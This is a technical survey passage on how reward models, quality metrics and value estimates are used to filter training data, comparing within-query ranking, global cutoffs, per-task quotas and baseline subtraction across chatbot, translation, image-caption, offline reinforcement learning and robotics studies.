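| URM-8B | 58% and 60% | 3.37 and 3.34 | 3.4% and 3.8% |
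| DPA-Mistral-7B | 54% and 57% | 3.21 and 3.19 | 8.0% and 8.5% |

A fixed threshold is meant to hold quality steady, so a scorer with perfectly comparable scores should accept more responses when a new collection has more good ones. The second model's nearly constant share therefore doesn't show that it alone has comparable scores. URM kept about twice the intended share, and its kept responses had slightly higher ratings than on HelpSteer, where they averaged 3.28. The second model's kept responses also had higher ratings, up from 3.17 and 3.30 on the two halves to 3.39, so its threshold may have been too strict for the new data. DPA is the clearest failure, because the mean rating of its kept responses fell from about 3.32 to 3.20, and the share rated below 2 rose to 8 percent or more.

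Even these averages are an imperfect test, because the mean quality above a cutoff rises when a collection contains more excellent responses, although the cutoff hasn't become stricter. The two datasets also had different raters and rating procedures, so a 3 in one may not equal a 3 in the other. A better check is to have the same people rate a sample of the responses that scored just above the cutoff in each collection. If the two samples are equally good, the cutoff marks the same quality in both collections. If the developer mainly needs a certain number of responses, it is simpler to set a new cutoff from the scores in the new collection.

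## Filtering and curating training data

Developers often rely mostly on a scorer to choose which prompts and answers to include in a training set. They may want the best answer to each prompt, the best prompt-answer pairs overall, or the examples that would teach the model most. How they should use the scores depends on which of these they want, and the resulting training sets can differ even if the scorer makes no errors.

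Suppose three prompts have two candidate answers each, and we know the quality of every answer exactly. We also know how good the model's own answers to each prompt are on average. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Prompt | Answer | Quality | Model's current average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a capital city | A1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Name a capital city | A2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
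| Summarize a tax rule | B1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Summarize a tax rule | B2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Write a legal argument | C1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Write a legal argument | C2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If there is room for three answers, choosing the best answer to each prompt gives A1, B1 and C1. Choosing the best prompt-answer pairs overall gives A1, A2 and B1. Choosing the answers that improve most on what the model already does gives C1, B1 and C2.

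Offsets between prompts don't matter when a developer picks the best answer to each prompt, because the scorer only has to compare answers within a prompt. Picking the best prompt-answer pairs from the whole pool requires a common scale. To find the examples that teach the model most, the developer needs each answer's difference from a baseline. If the same scorer also rates the model's own answers to those prompts, its offset cancels in that difference. But an answer can be much better than the baseline and still be poor, like C2, which is twice as good as the model's usual legal argument. The developer may therefore want a minimum standard as well, which also requires a common scale.

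### Local and global ranking in RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, chose the first of these aims. Their method repeats rounds of rejection sampling. In each round, the model generates K responses to each prompt and trains on the best one, a procedure they call local ranking. They also describe a global version, in which the model writes one response per prompt and trains on the top 1/K of the whole batch.

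They mainly used the local version because their reward model had learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and they considered comparisons across prompts "meaningless". But they also noted that global ranking uses samples more efficiently and would be suitable if rewards were comparable across prompts.

That advantage can be estimated if quality is normally distributed and both versions keep one response in K. Local ranking keeps the best of K responses to each prompt, which beats the average by a multiple of the standard deviation within prompts. Global ranking keeps the top 1/K of the batch, which beats the average by a multiple of the total standard deviation. For K = 4, the multiples are 1.03 and 1.27. If the total variance is 1 and 26 percent of it lies between prompts, as in the HelpSteer ratings, local ranking gains 0.89 and global ranking gains 1.27. For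 K = 32, the gains are 1.78 and 2.25.

These figures assume exact scores. An independent offset lowers only the global gain, and the two versions break even when the offset's variance reaches about 1.06 for K = 4 or 0.60 for K = 32. So a reward model can have fairly large offsets before local ranking selects better responses on average, and "meaningless" was probably too strong. But part of the gain from global ranking comes from dropping prompts that the model handles badly, and those may be the prompts the model most needs to train on.

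Dong and colleagues also tested RAFT with noisy rewards. In one version, they added random noise to the reward of every response. They also picked a fifth of the prompts at random and, for each one, shifted the rewards of all its responses by the same amount, between −0.75 and 1. RAFT still trained well, but a shared shift doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank against each other, so only the noise on individual responses tested local ranking.

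### One cutoff for a whole dataset

Many later pipelines apply one cutoff to all prompts. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Korean company Naver, describes using a language model to score each non-reasoning example for helpfulness and safety, then discarding examples with low scores. For reasoning data, the team checks whether a program can verify the final answer. This check means the same thing for every problem, so it avoids much of the difficulty of comparing scores across prompts.

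*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing such data, averages a judge's scores on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty and compares the average with a single threshold, 0.7 in its example. In a preference pair, the chosen answer must score above the threshold and the rejected answer below it. The toolkit drops pairs in which both answers pass, on the grounds that the two answers differ too little to be useful.

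This rule makes offsets matter again, because whether a pair stays now depends on how high its scores are. A pair scored 0.95 and 0.75 drops out, while a pair scored 0.72 and 0.68 stays, though its gap is only a fifth as large. The first pair would also have stayed if the judge had scored both answers 0.1 lower. A developer who wants contrast could instead require a minimum gap, which no offset can change.

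The same cutoff can also mean something very different with another judge. *Bagpiper* (2026), which trains a model for audio tasks, keeps examples whose average score on five criteria is above 3. Two judges scored the same pool.

| Judge | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.38 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.94 | 100% |

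The filter has no effect with the second judge. A higher cutoff would restore the share of examples kept, but half of that judge's scores lie within 0.19 points of each other, so small scoring errors would determine much of the selection. The first judge, which the team chose for its pipeline, isn't much safer. Its median score is only 0.19 above the cutoff, so if it scored some type of request 0.2 points too low, the filter would remove examples of that type that deserved the median score.

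### What a cutoff does to the mix of prompts

An offset of this kind changes the mix of prompts in the dataset. As we saw, reward models tend to give lower scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed and we keep the top 30 percent, a gap of that size between the shorter and longer halves of the prompts means that about 61 percent of the responses we keep come from the shorter half.

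Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, observed such a shift in the mix when they filtered Tulu and SmolTalk, two public datasets for fine-tuning chatbots. A language model labelled each example with a task type, the quality of the user's request and a reward for the response. For single-turn examples, clearer requests tended to get responses with higher rewards, so a cutoff on the reward also selects for clear requests.

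The team first tested a strict filter on about 100,000 examples from each dataset. The filter kept only examples with an excellent request. Multi-turn conversations also needed the top reward of 5, and single-turn examples needed a reward above the median. This left about 80,000 examples. Information-seeking requests made up only 12 percent of them, compared with 20 percent in SmolTalk and 25 percent in Tulu. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the filtered set solved 48.8 percent of HumanEval's coding problems, compared with 50.6 percent when trained on the Tulu sample and 52.4 percent when trained on the SmolTalk sample.

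To fix this, the team added about 3,000 examples from the task types whose scores had fallen, using slightly lower standards. A single-turn example now needed a reward above the lower quartile if its request was excellent, and above the upper quartile if its request was good. The HumanEval score rose to 51.2 percent, and the score on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 66.6 to 69.5 percent. The instruction-following score rose from 49.2 to 52.5 for a smaller model but fell slightly for Llama.

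I wouldn't read much into the individual scores. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the improvement there is only four more solved. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the repaired set scored 48.55 with Llama, below the unfiltered SmolTalk sample at 48.88. When the team applied the same recipe to the full datasets, the result scored 51.62, ahead of SmolTalk at 51.38 with 27 percent fewer examples and ahead of Tulu at 50.32 with 14 percent fewer. The main argument for the recipe is that it gives similar results with less data. The shift in the task mix is much clearer than its effect on the trained model.

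The fix is to use a separate cutoff for each type of task. A simpler version is a quota, which keeps the same fraction of every type. Whether this improves average quality depends on why the types score differently. Suppose half of a pool is code and half is chat, and we keep 30 percent of the pool. Scores within each half are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and code scores 1 point higher on average.

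| | One cutoff | 30% of each half |
|---|---|---|
| Code's share of the kept examples | 77% | 50% |
| Mean quality if code's lead is only an offset | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Mean quality if code really is better | 1.80 | 1.66 |

Quality is measured relative to the chat average. The quota raises quality by 0.13 if the lead is an offset and lowers it by 0.14 if the lead is real. If we don't know which is true, the expected difference in quality is small, so we can choose based on the mix we want. This no longer holds if one type is so bad that hardly any of it is worth including.

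### A fine-tuning test without a clear answer

So far, better selection has meant a higher mean rating of the selected responses, but a developer cares about the model that comes out of training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made a first attempt to connect the two. They kept the top 30 percent of a training pool by raw score and, separately, the top 30 percent by centered score. The two filters chose quite different data. The Jaccard index of the two sets (the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one) was 0.30, which means that they shared 46 percent of their items. Two random 30 percent samples would share about 30 percent.

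They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,449 preference pairs from each set, once with all the weights trainable and once with a low-rank update, which trains far fewer parameters. In comparisons scored by language-model judges, the trained models beat the starting model 50 to 51 percent of the time, and neither filter's model clearly beat the other's.

The test was too weak to show whether the choice of filter matters. Neither set produced a policy that the judges clearly preferred to the original model, so there was little improvement to compare between the filters. The training did have some effect. In the low-rank version, the policies' implicit rewards ordered 66 to 69 percent of new pairs correctly, and only 2 to 7 percent of their responses were identical to the original model's.

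The judges were a large part of the problem. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge gave the same verdict on 22 to 27 percent of the prompts and the other on 8 to 12 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the judges were mostly choosing by position. If a judge responds to quality on only a tenth of the prompts and the rest average out to ties, a policy that wins 60 percent of that tenth scores 51 percent overall. A real difference could easily go undetected, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski conclude that they have shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

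It is therefore still unproved that the higher-rated selection trains a better model. Reference centering is known to lower the rated quality of the selection, but that doesn't prove it trains a worse model, because a response can have a high rating and teach the model nothing new. DPO may also be an insensitive test. It learns from the contrast between two responses to a prompt, so the overall quality of the pair matters less than in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates the selected responses directly.

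### Filtering and re-ranking translations

Machine translation offers more evidence, partly because researchers have tested the same scorers on both kinds of decision. A translation system learns from pairs of a sentence and its translation, mostly taken from the web. Each source sentence usually has only one translation, so a filter can only compare across queries, meaning translations of different sentences. Once the system is trained, the same scorer may have to choose among several translations of one sentence, which is called re-ranking.

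In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) measured the two abilities separately on Chinese-to-English translations that professionals had checked for errors. A translation lost 1 point for each minor error, or 0.1 if the error was in punctuation, and 5 points for most major errors. It counted as good if it lost at most 4 points and as perfect if it lost at most 1.

For filtering, they set a cutoff on each metric's scores and computed its precision P, the share of accepted translations that were good, and its recall R, the share of good translations that it accepted. They combined these into

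F = 1.5 · P · R / (0.5 · P + R)

which gives precision more weight, because a bad translation that gets through does more damage than a good one that drops out. For re-ranking, each metric chose among 15 translations of every sentence.

| Metric | Filtering, good | Filtering, perfect | Picks a best translation | Mean human score of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-QE-XL | 79.64 | 68.10 | 36.09% | −2.83 |
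| CometKiwi | 79.37 | 65.35 | 39.28% | −2.61 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 78.72 | 65.22 | 33.52% | −3.59 |
| COMET-QE | 77.60 | 62.35 | 37.35% | −2.66 |
| Random scores | 72.78 | 52.21 | 29.04% | −3.74 |

MetricX-23-QE-XL was the best filter among the openly available metrics that need no reference translation, but CometKiwi was the better re-ranker. COMET-QE-MQM filtered better than COMET-QE but re-ranked worse, doing hardly better than chance at choosing among translations of the same sentence. Choosing between those two by their re-ranking results would therefore have given the worse filter.

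As the sentinel metrics showed, though, part of a good filtering result may come from discarding hard sentences, which a training set may need.

The best cutoffs also changed with the data. For MetricX-23-QE-XL, the best cutoff for good translations was −3.57 on the 2023 test data and −5.45 on the 2022 data. Applying the 2022 cutoff to the 2023 data raised recall from 83.4 to 91.9 percent and lowered precision from 77.9 to 73.4 percent. Accepting every translation would give 64 percent precision, since 64 percent of them were good, so the 2022 cutoff lost about a third of the precision gained by filtering.

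The best cutoffs also differed between language pairs. The same score may stand for different quality in different languages, but Perrella and colleagues point out that a lenient cutoff can also work well where most translations are good. Human scores for translations just above one fixed cutoff in each language pair would distinguish these explanations, as with thresholds for chatbot responses.

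### Training on the better half

Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Data Like Better Data*, filtered the standard training collections for English paired with German, Japanese and Chinese. Each collection had more than 30 million sentence pairs, and they kept half of each. They set the cutoff separately for each language pair, so scores only had to be comparable within a language pair. A single cutoff would also have required scores to be comparable across language pairs, and could have shrunk one collection much more than another.

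They then trained a new translation system on each half. These were the COMET22 scores for English to German on the 2023 test.

| Training data | COMET22 score |
|---|---|
| Random half | 80.8 |
| Everything | 81.8 |
| Best half by Bicleaner, a noise detector | 82.2 |
| Best half by CometKiwi | 82.9 |
| Best half by BLEURT-QE | 83.5 |

Training on the better half of the data raised scores by up to 1.7 points over using everything, while training on a random half lowered them by a point. The largest gains on the same year's tests were 2.3 points for Japanese and 2.8 for Chinese. On a set of technical talks, the filters did not improve scores in several translation directions. If a filter removes unusual or difficult sentences, we would expect the gains to disappear on specialized material. Quality metrics also miss some kinds of web noise, so Peter and colleagues still recommend applying an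 ordinary noise filter first.

These results are better evidence than ratings of the selected sentences, because they describe the trained systems. But an automatic metric graded those systems, and it can score a system too highly if the same metric or a related one selected the training data. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. Its experiment reduced 10 million sentence pairs to 80,000 in four ways, trained the same 2-billion-parameter model on each set, and graded the results with several metrics. The three sets chosen by metrics barely overlapped. These are the scores for English to Chinese.

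| Filter | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET-QE | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

Each of the three filtering metrics gives its best score to the model trained on its own selection. All the filters beat random choice in this table, including on BLEU, which counts matching word sequences and has little in common with neural metrics. So we can be fairly confident that filtering helped, but we can't use the neural metrics to determine which filter was best. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection has the best BLEU score, but BLEU is too crude a measure to show that CometKiwi is the best filter.

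Peter and colleagues evaluated with COMET22 because BLEURT was too closely related to one of their filters, and they found the same trends with BLEU. But COMET22 belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, so the comparison between the filters is less reliable than the comparison with unfiltered data.

### Subtracting a baseline from image-caption scores

Image generators and image search rely on models trained on captioned images. One such model, CLIP, turns an image and its caption into two vectors. The cosine of the angle between them, called the CLIP score, measures how well the two match. *DataComp* (2023) is a benchmark for filtering captioned images. It fixes the pool and the training procedure, so submissions differ only in the data they select. One of its standard baselines keeps the 30 percent of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

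Raw CLIP scores have a bias that resembles an offset. A caption that contains the word "image" matches almost any picture fairly well, and a plain picture matches many different words. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, correct for this by comparing each pair with mismatched ones. Write s(v,l) for the CLIP score of image v with caption l. The corrected score of pair i is s(vᵢ,lᵢ) − R, where

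R = (τ/2) · [ log Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ,lⱼ)/τ) + log Σⱼ exp(s(vⱼ,lᵢ)/τ) ]

The sums run over a random batch of pairs, including pair i, and τ is a small constant from CLIP's training. The first sum measures how well the image matches all the captions in the batch, and the second measures how well the caption matches all the images. The method averages the result over ten batches.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the batch has 1,000 other pairs. A vague caption scores 0.30 with its own image, and every mismatch on either side scores 0.28. R is then about 0.35, so the corrected score is −0.05. A specific caption scores only 0.27 with its own image, but its mismatches score 0.15. The pair's own match dominates both sums, so R is almost exactly 0.27 and the corrected score is close to zero, which now ranks the specific caption above the vague one.

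Wang and colleagues tried three models as the scorer, two from OpenAI and one, DFN-P, that other researchers had trained specifically for filtering. They trained a model on each selection and averaged its results over 38 tasks. Training on the whole pool gave an average of 25.6.

| Scorer | Retention | Raw score | Corrected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14 | 30% | 32.2 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
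| OpenAI L/14 | 20% | 31.0 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 30% | 33.2 | 33.6 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 20% | 32.2 | 33.0 | 0.8 |
| DFN-P | 30% | 32.7 | 33.2 | 0.5 |
| DFN-P | 20% | 33.1 | 33.8 | 0.7 |
| DFN-P | 17.5% | 33.8 | 34.7 | 0.9 |
| DFN-P | 15% | 31.6 | 34.6 | 3.0 |

The correction helped in every case, and it helped more when the filter was stricter. That makes sense if vague captions and plain images crowd the very top of the raw ranking. (The gain of 3.0 may be exaggerated, because the raw score did unusually badly at that retention.)

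A baseline helps here, even though reference centering lowered the quality of selected chatbot responses. The likely reason is that the chatbot references were real attempts to answer the prompt, whereas the baseline for an image comes mostly from captions that belong to other images. Those scores reflect how easily the image matches anything, but little about whether its own caption is right, so subtracting them removes mostly error.

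DFN-P is another scorer that is better at selection than at its ordinary task. It classifies 45 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 75 percent for OpenAI's L/14 model. Yet data selected by its raw scores gave an average of 33.8, compared with 32.2 for L/14, when each used the best retention rate tried.

### Baselines for relevance and difficulty

A well-matched image and caption may still be useless for the target task. Wang and colleagues also measured how close each image was to images from the target tasks. Combining this measure with the L/14 model's corrected score raised the average from 32.9 to 35.0, a larger gain than the correction had produced. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) trains a scorer to estimate usefulness directly. It weights the examples in a batch by their scores, updates a CLIP model with the weighted batch, and measures the updated model's error on data from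 a target task. It then adjusts the scorer to give higher scores to examples that reduce this error. Since the batches mix examples from the whole pool, this training pushes all scores toward one scale.

Informative examples aren't necessarily the best ones, though, since a caption can be highly specific and still describe the wrong picture. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) selected pairs whose captions or images were unusually specific. With a quarter of the data, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points over no filtering, but it didn't beat filtering by the plain CLIP score.

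For text, the classic relevance baseline comes from Robert Moore and William Lewis, who proposed it in 2010. They wanted sentences that resemble a small collection from one field, such as medicine. Their method trains one language model on that collection and another on general text, and scores a sentence by

H_in − H_gen

where each H is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits per word that the model needs to encode the sentence. The method keeps the sentences with the lowest difference.

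The second term corrects for how predictable a sentence is in general. Without it, common phrases would score best. Suppose the medical model uses 4 bits per word for "thank you very much" and 6 for a sentence about kidney function, while the general model uses 3.5 and 8. Lower scores are better, so the medical model alone would favor the polite phrase. Subtracting the general model's figures gives 0.5 and −2, which puts the kidney sentence first. Peter and colleagues note that a related idea, with two translation systems in place of the language models, won the first translation-filtering contest in 2018.

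When the aim is to teach the model something it can't yet do, the baseline is the model's own performance. *EQA-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for agents that answer questions about their surroundings, samples several evaluations of each answer and counts an evaluation as correct if its score is close enough to the true one. It keeps the correct evaluations unless all of them were correct, which it treats as a sign that the example is too easy. With eight samples, an answer with seven correct evaluations contributes those seven, but an answer with eight contributes none. A global quality filter would have no reason to discard those eight. Such baselines can be rough, since a single unlucky sample here decides whether the other seven are kept.

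### A procedure for choosing a training set

These results suggest an order of work for someone who has a pool and a scorer.

1. Write down the aim before looking at any scores. "Remove bad answers", "find the best answer to each prompt" and "improve the model at legal writing" call for different selections.

2. Choose the comparison that fits the aim. For the best answer to each prompt, rank within prompts. For the best pairs overall, start with raw scores, and correct them only if labels that are comparable across prompts show that the correction helps. For examples that teach, subtract a baseline, and check that it measures something the training set doesn't need, such as general predictability or what the model can already do.

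3. If the model has to cover certain languages, subjects or task types, give each a quota or its own cutoff. Compare the mix before and after filtering even if you set no quotas.

4. Compare the selection with that of a simpler rule, and look at the items that only one of them keeps. If quality ratings have a standard deviation of 1, rating 200 promoted and 200 displaced items gives their difference in mean quality a standard error of 0.1. Read some of them too. In an early version of RAFT, the reward model favoured responses with emoji and hash signs, and Dong and colleagues noticed because the variety of the filtered responses dropped quickly.

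5. Train on both selections, and on a random one of the same size. Use several random seeds, and grade the models with people, verifiable tasks or a metric unrelated to either filter. First make sure that training changes the model enough for the test to detect. If a judge compares the two models, it takes about 2,500 independent comparisons to bring the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent down to one percentage point.

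## Comparing states in search and offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the query is a state, such as a position in a game or the view from a robot's cameras, and the candidates are the actions available there. The field has separate names for a score with its baseline and without it. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, give the standard definitions. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The *state value* V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take, and the *advantage* A(s,a) is the difference between the two:

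V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage is the action value minus the state's average action value under the policy. Subtracting this average removes any offset that the state's action values share, so the policy's average advantage is zero in every state, good or bad.

Suppose an agent has recorded its behaviour in an easy state and a hard one, and Q is the chance of eventual success after an action. The agent tried the same two actions equally often in each state, so V for each state is the mean of its two Q values.

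| State | Action | Q | V | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | E1 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| Easy | E2 | 0.85 | 0.875 | −0.025 |
| Hard | H1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Hard | H2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Keeping the top half by Q selects E1 and E2, so it retains the worse action in the easy state and drops the better action in the hard state. Keeping the top half by advantage selects H1 and E1, the better action in each state.

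The selection by Q has the higher mean quality, 0.875 against 0.65. But a new policy trained to imitate those actions would copy both actions in the easy state, as before, and have no example to follow in the hard state. If it keeps choosing at random there, and the two states come up equally often, its success rate stays at 56 percent. Training on the selection by advantage raises the rate to 65 percent. Selected quality is a misleading measure here because the agent can't choose which states it has to act in.

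The opposite holds if the task is to choose which state to search further. Suppose the two states are half-finished proofs and there is only time to work on one. Their values, 0.875 and 0.25, are enough to choose between them. The advantages average zero in both states, and the largest one belongs to the hard state, so a search guided by advantages would pick the wrong proof.

### Easy starts and lucky outcomes

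Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed record of past behaviour. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions. Each recorded attempt is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. If the record mixes good and bad attempts, a developer can filter it before cloning. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) describes the obvious filter, which keeps only the top k percent of trajectories by return.

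An attempt may earn a high return just because it started from an easy state. If the two states in the table are starting points and a success earns 1, every successful attempt has the same return, and 78 percent of the successes come from the easy start. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, correct for this by fitting a model that predicts the return from the starting state and subtracting its prediction from the actual return. A success from the easy start then counts for 0.125 and one from the hard start for 0.75.

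Trajectory weighting keeps every trajectory but samples each with a weight proportional to exp(G/α), where G is its return, or to exp((G − V(s₀))/α), where V(s₀) is the value of its starting state. The constant α sets how strongly training favours the best trajectories. In tests on 62 datasets, with three offline algorithms and with plain cloning, both versions clearly improved results on datasets with a few good trajectories among many poor ones, and did at least as well as uniform sampling elsewhere. These results support favouring good trajectories, but they don't settle how much it helps to correct for easy starts by subtracting V(s₀).

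Subtracting the value of the starting state from a return doesn't remove the effect of luck after the start. Suppose a safe action always returns 0.6, while a risky one returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The record has 100 attempts with each, and 30 of the risky ones succeed. The 30 highest returns all come from the risky action. A policy that copies them always takes the risky action and averages 0.3, which is worse than the 0.45 of the recorded behaviour. Both actions start from the same state, so subtracting V = 0.45 from every return leaves the order unchanged. We have to average the returns of each action before subtracting V. That gives action values of 0.6 and 0.3, and advantages of 0.15 and −0.15.

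This is why the theory behind return weighting assumes that an action always has the same result. Hong and colleagues prove that the assumption is necessary, though they found that their weights can still help when it does not hold.

Filtering whole trajectories also discards the good stretches of poor attempts. According to *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, the shortfall of a policy cloned from filtered data, compared with the best policy, still grows in proportion to the length of the task. With offline reinforcement learning on noisy data, the shortfall may grow only with the square root of the length, so making a task four times as long would double it instead of quadrupling it.

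A strict cutoff also has a drawback. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained policies to produce a requested return, and compared keeping only the top 10 percent of trajectories with a softer weighting that keeps them all. With a conservative penalty added to both, the soft weighting beat the basic method on nine datasets, while the strict filter beat it on five. The penalty alone beat it on six, so the strict filter seems to have undone some of the penalty's benefit.

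### Filtering by advantage

*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) brings together methods that filter single actions instead of whole trajectories. A binary filter clones every action with a positive advantage and ignores the rest. An exponential filter weights each action by exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β is a constant the developer chooses.

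The binary filter doesn't compare states. It checks whether an action beats the average for its state, which depends only on that state's action values, so neither an offset nor a query-level scale can change the result. Offsets don't affect the exponential filter either, but scale does. With β = 10 in the two-state example, the better action gets 62 percent of the weight in the easy state and 95 percent in the hard one, and the hard state gets 70 percent of all the weight. This extra weight may be what we want, since the choice matters more in the hard state, but it would be a mistake if that state's values were merely on a stretched scale.

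Reward scales vary a lot between tasks. Grigsby and Qi tried nine exponential filters, with different values of β and ways of normalizing the advantages, on three simulated movement tasks. One filter had the best score on walker2d (4,509) but the worst on hopper (26, compared with 3,622 for the best filter). A filter's rank on one task was a poor guide to its rank on another, so they used the binary filter for the rest of their experiments.

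The binary filter has weaknesses too. It typically rejected more than half of the data, and in some cases 90 percent, which left few examples in each training batch. To address this, Grigsby and Qi sampled high-advantage actions more often, and their agents could then learn strong policies from data in which poor actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. Many estimated advantages were also so close to zero that noise could flip their sign.

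An error in V is worse than random noise because it shifts the advantage of every action in the state by the same amount. If we estimate V for the easy state at 0.925 instead of 0.875, both of its actions appear to have negative advantages and the filter drops them.

### Thresholds for robots

Recent robot policies often estimate the advantage from state values alone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, use

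A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

with N = 50 when they adapt a robot to a task. This subtracts the values of two different states. An offset shared by all states of a task cancels, but one that differs between the two states stays in. The formula therefore needs values that are comparable along a trajectory, though not necessarily between tasks.

The robots make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The value network predicts the negative of the number of steps left until success, divided by the length of the task's longest episode. This puts every task on a scale from −1 to 0, but a step counts for less in tasks with a longer maximum episode. If the longest episodes last 200 seconds in one task and 600 in another, saving 10 seconds is worth 0.05 in the first and 0.017 in the second. A single threshold above zero would therefore favour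 the shorter task.

Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task. In general training, about 30 percent of each task's demonstrations count as positive. When they adapt the policy to one task, they usually aim to count about 40 percent of the robot's own attempts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where training on demonstrations gave reliable but slow policies, they count only about 10 percent. In effect, each task has a quota that the developer sets according to what the policy still has to learn.

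The method also keeps the negative examples, training on every action with a text label marking its advantage as positive or negative. At run time, the policy receives the positive label. Adding data from the robots' own practice more than doubled the tasks completed per hour for espresso and mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On the T-shirt task, advantage-weighted cloning on the same data reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show what the separate thresholds contribute.

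In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one rule to filter pooled demonstrations of four tasks. Their model estimates how many seconds remain until a task is complete, so its estimates have the same unit for every task. They kept a video frame only if the estimated remaining time fell overall during the next 50 steps. They then trained one policy on all the data and another on the filtered data, and tested each policy 20 times per task.

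| Task | Success with all data | Success with filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Put bread in a basket | 30% | 70% |
| Serve a steak with a spatula | 70% | 75% |
| Move a box with two arms | 0% | 25% |
| Put a box in a drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 35.0% | 42.5% |

The average gain is six more successes in 80 trials, and it hides a complete failure on the drawer task. Huang and colleagues suspect that the camera view doesn't show whether the grip is stable or the box lines up with the drawer. If so, careful alignment looks like no progress, and the filter removes the frames the robot most needs to learn from. Putting scores in a common unit doesn't help if the scorer's input lacks information that matters in some states. Anyone who filters a mixed pool this way should check how much of each task, and of each stage within it, remains after filtering.

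*Robo-ValueRL* (2026) illustrates why the right threshold differs between tasks even with the same value estimates. When a robot inserts a chip, about ten frames can decide the outcome, and a lenient threshold lets in many mediocre movements from before the insertion. In block sorting, which takes longer, a strict threshold throws out many useful actions.

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, use a single baseline for a whole dataset. They subtract the mean return over all time steps of all attempts and call the result an advantage. But the top fraction by this measure is simply the top fraction by return. In the two-state example the constant is 0.5625, and a cutoff at zero keeps both easy actions and neither hard one. (Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, also subtract one constant for all states, the average reward over time, so their method doesn't center by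 state despite its name.)

The return in *D&A* counts the progress still to come, so it falls even during a flawless demonstration. If progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, the return falls from about 1 to about 0. With a baseline of 0.4, the last 40 percent of that demonstration would count as below average.

The method still worked well where Memmel and colleagues tried it. They recorded 50 good, 50 clumsy and 50 failed attempts at moving a red book into a box. A policy cloned from the good and clumsy attempts succeeded 20 percent of the time, while the one trained with advantage labels succeeded 100 percent of the time. All the attempts were at one task, and labelling actions instead of discarding them kept the late steps in the data. I wouldn't expect the same baseline to work for a pool that mixes easy and hard tasks.

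Another experiment ranked actions by how much progress followed within a short stretch, using the current state's own progress as the baseline, and kept the top 35 percent of the dataset. The policy trained on the filtered data took 18.8 seconds per success, compared with 28.5 for one trained on the full dataset.

### Choosing which state to expand

Tree search builds a solution step by step. Each node is a state, such as a partial proof, and the program has to decide which nodes to extend. *Best-first search* keeps a list of all the nodes it hasn't extended and extends the one with the highest score next. *Beam search* extends all its current nodes and keeps the B results with the highest scores. Both methods compare nodes with different parents, so ordering each parent's children correctly isn't enough.

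Suppose node P has two children whose chances of leading to a solution are 0.6 and 0.5, and node R has two whose chances are 0.3 and 0.1. The scorer adds 0.6 to the score of each of R's children, giving them 0.9 and 0.7. A beam of two keeps both of R's children and permanently discards P's. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one kept node leads to a solution is 0.37, compared with 0.80 for P's two children.

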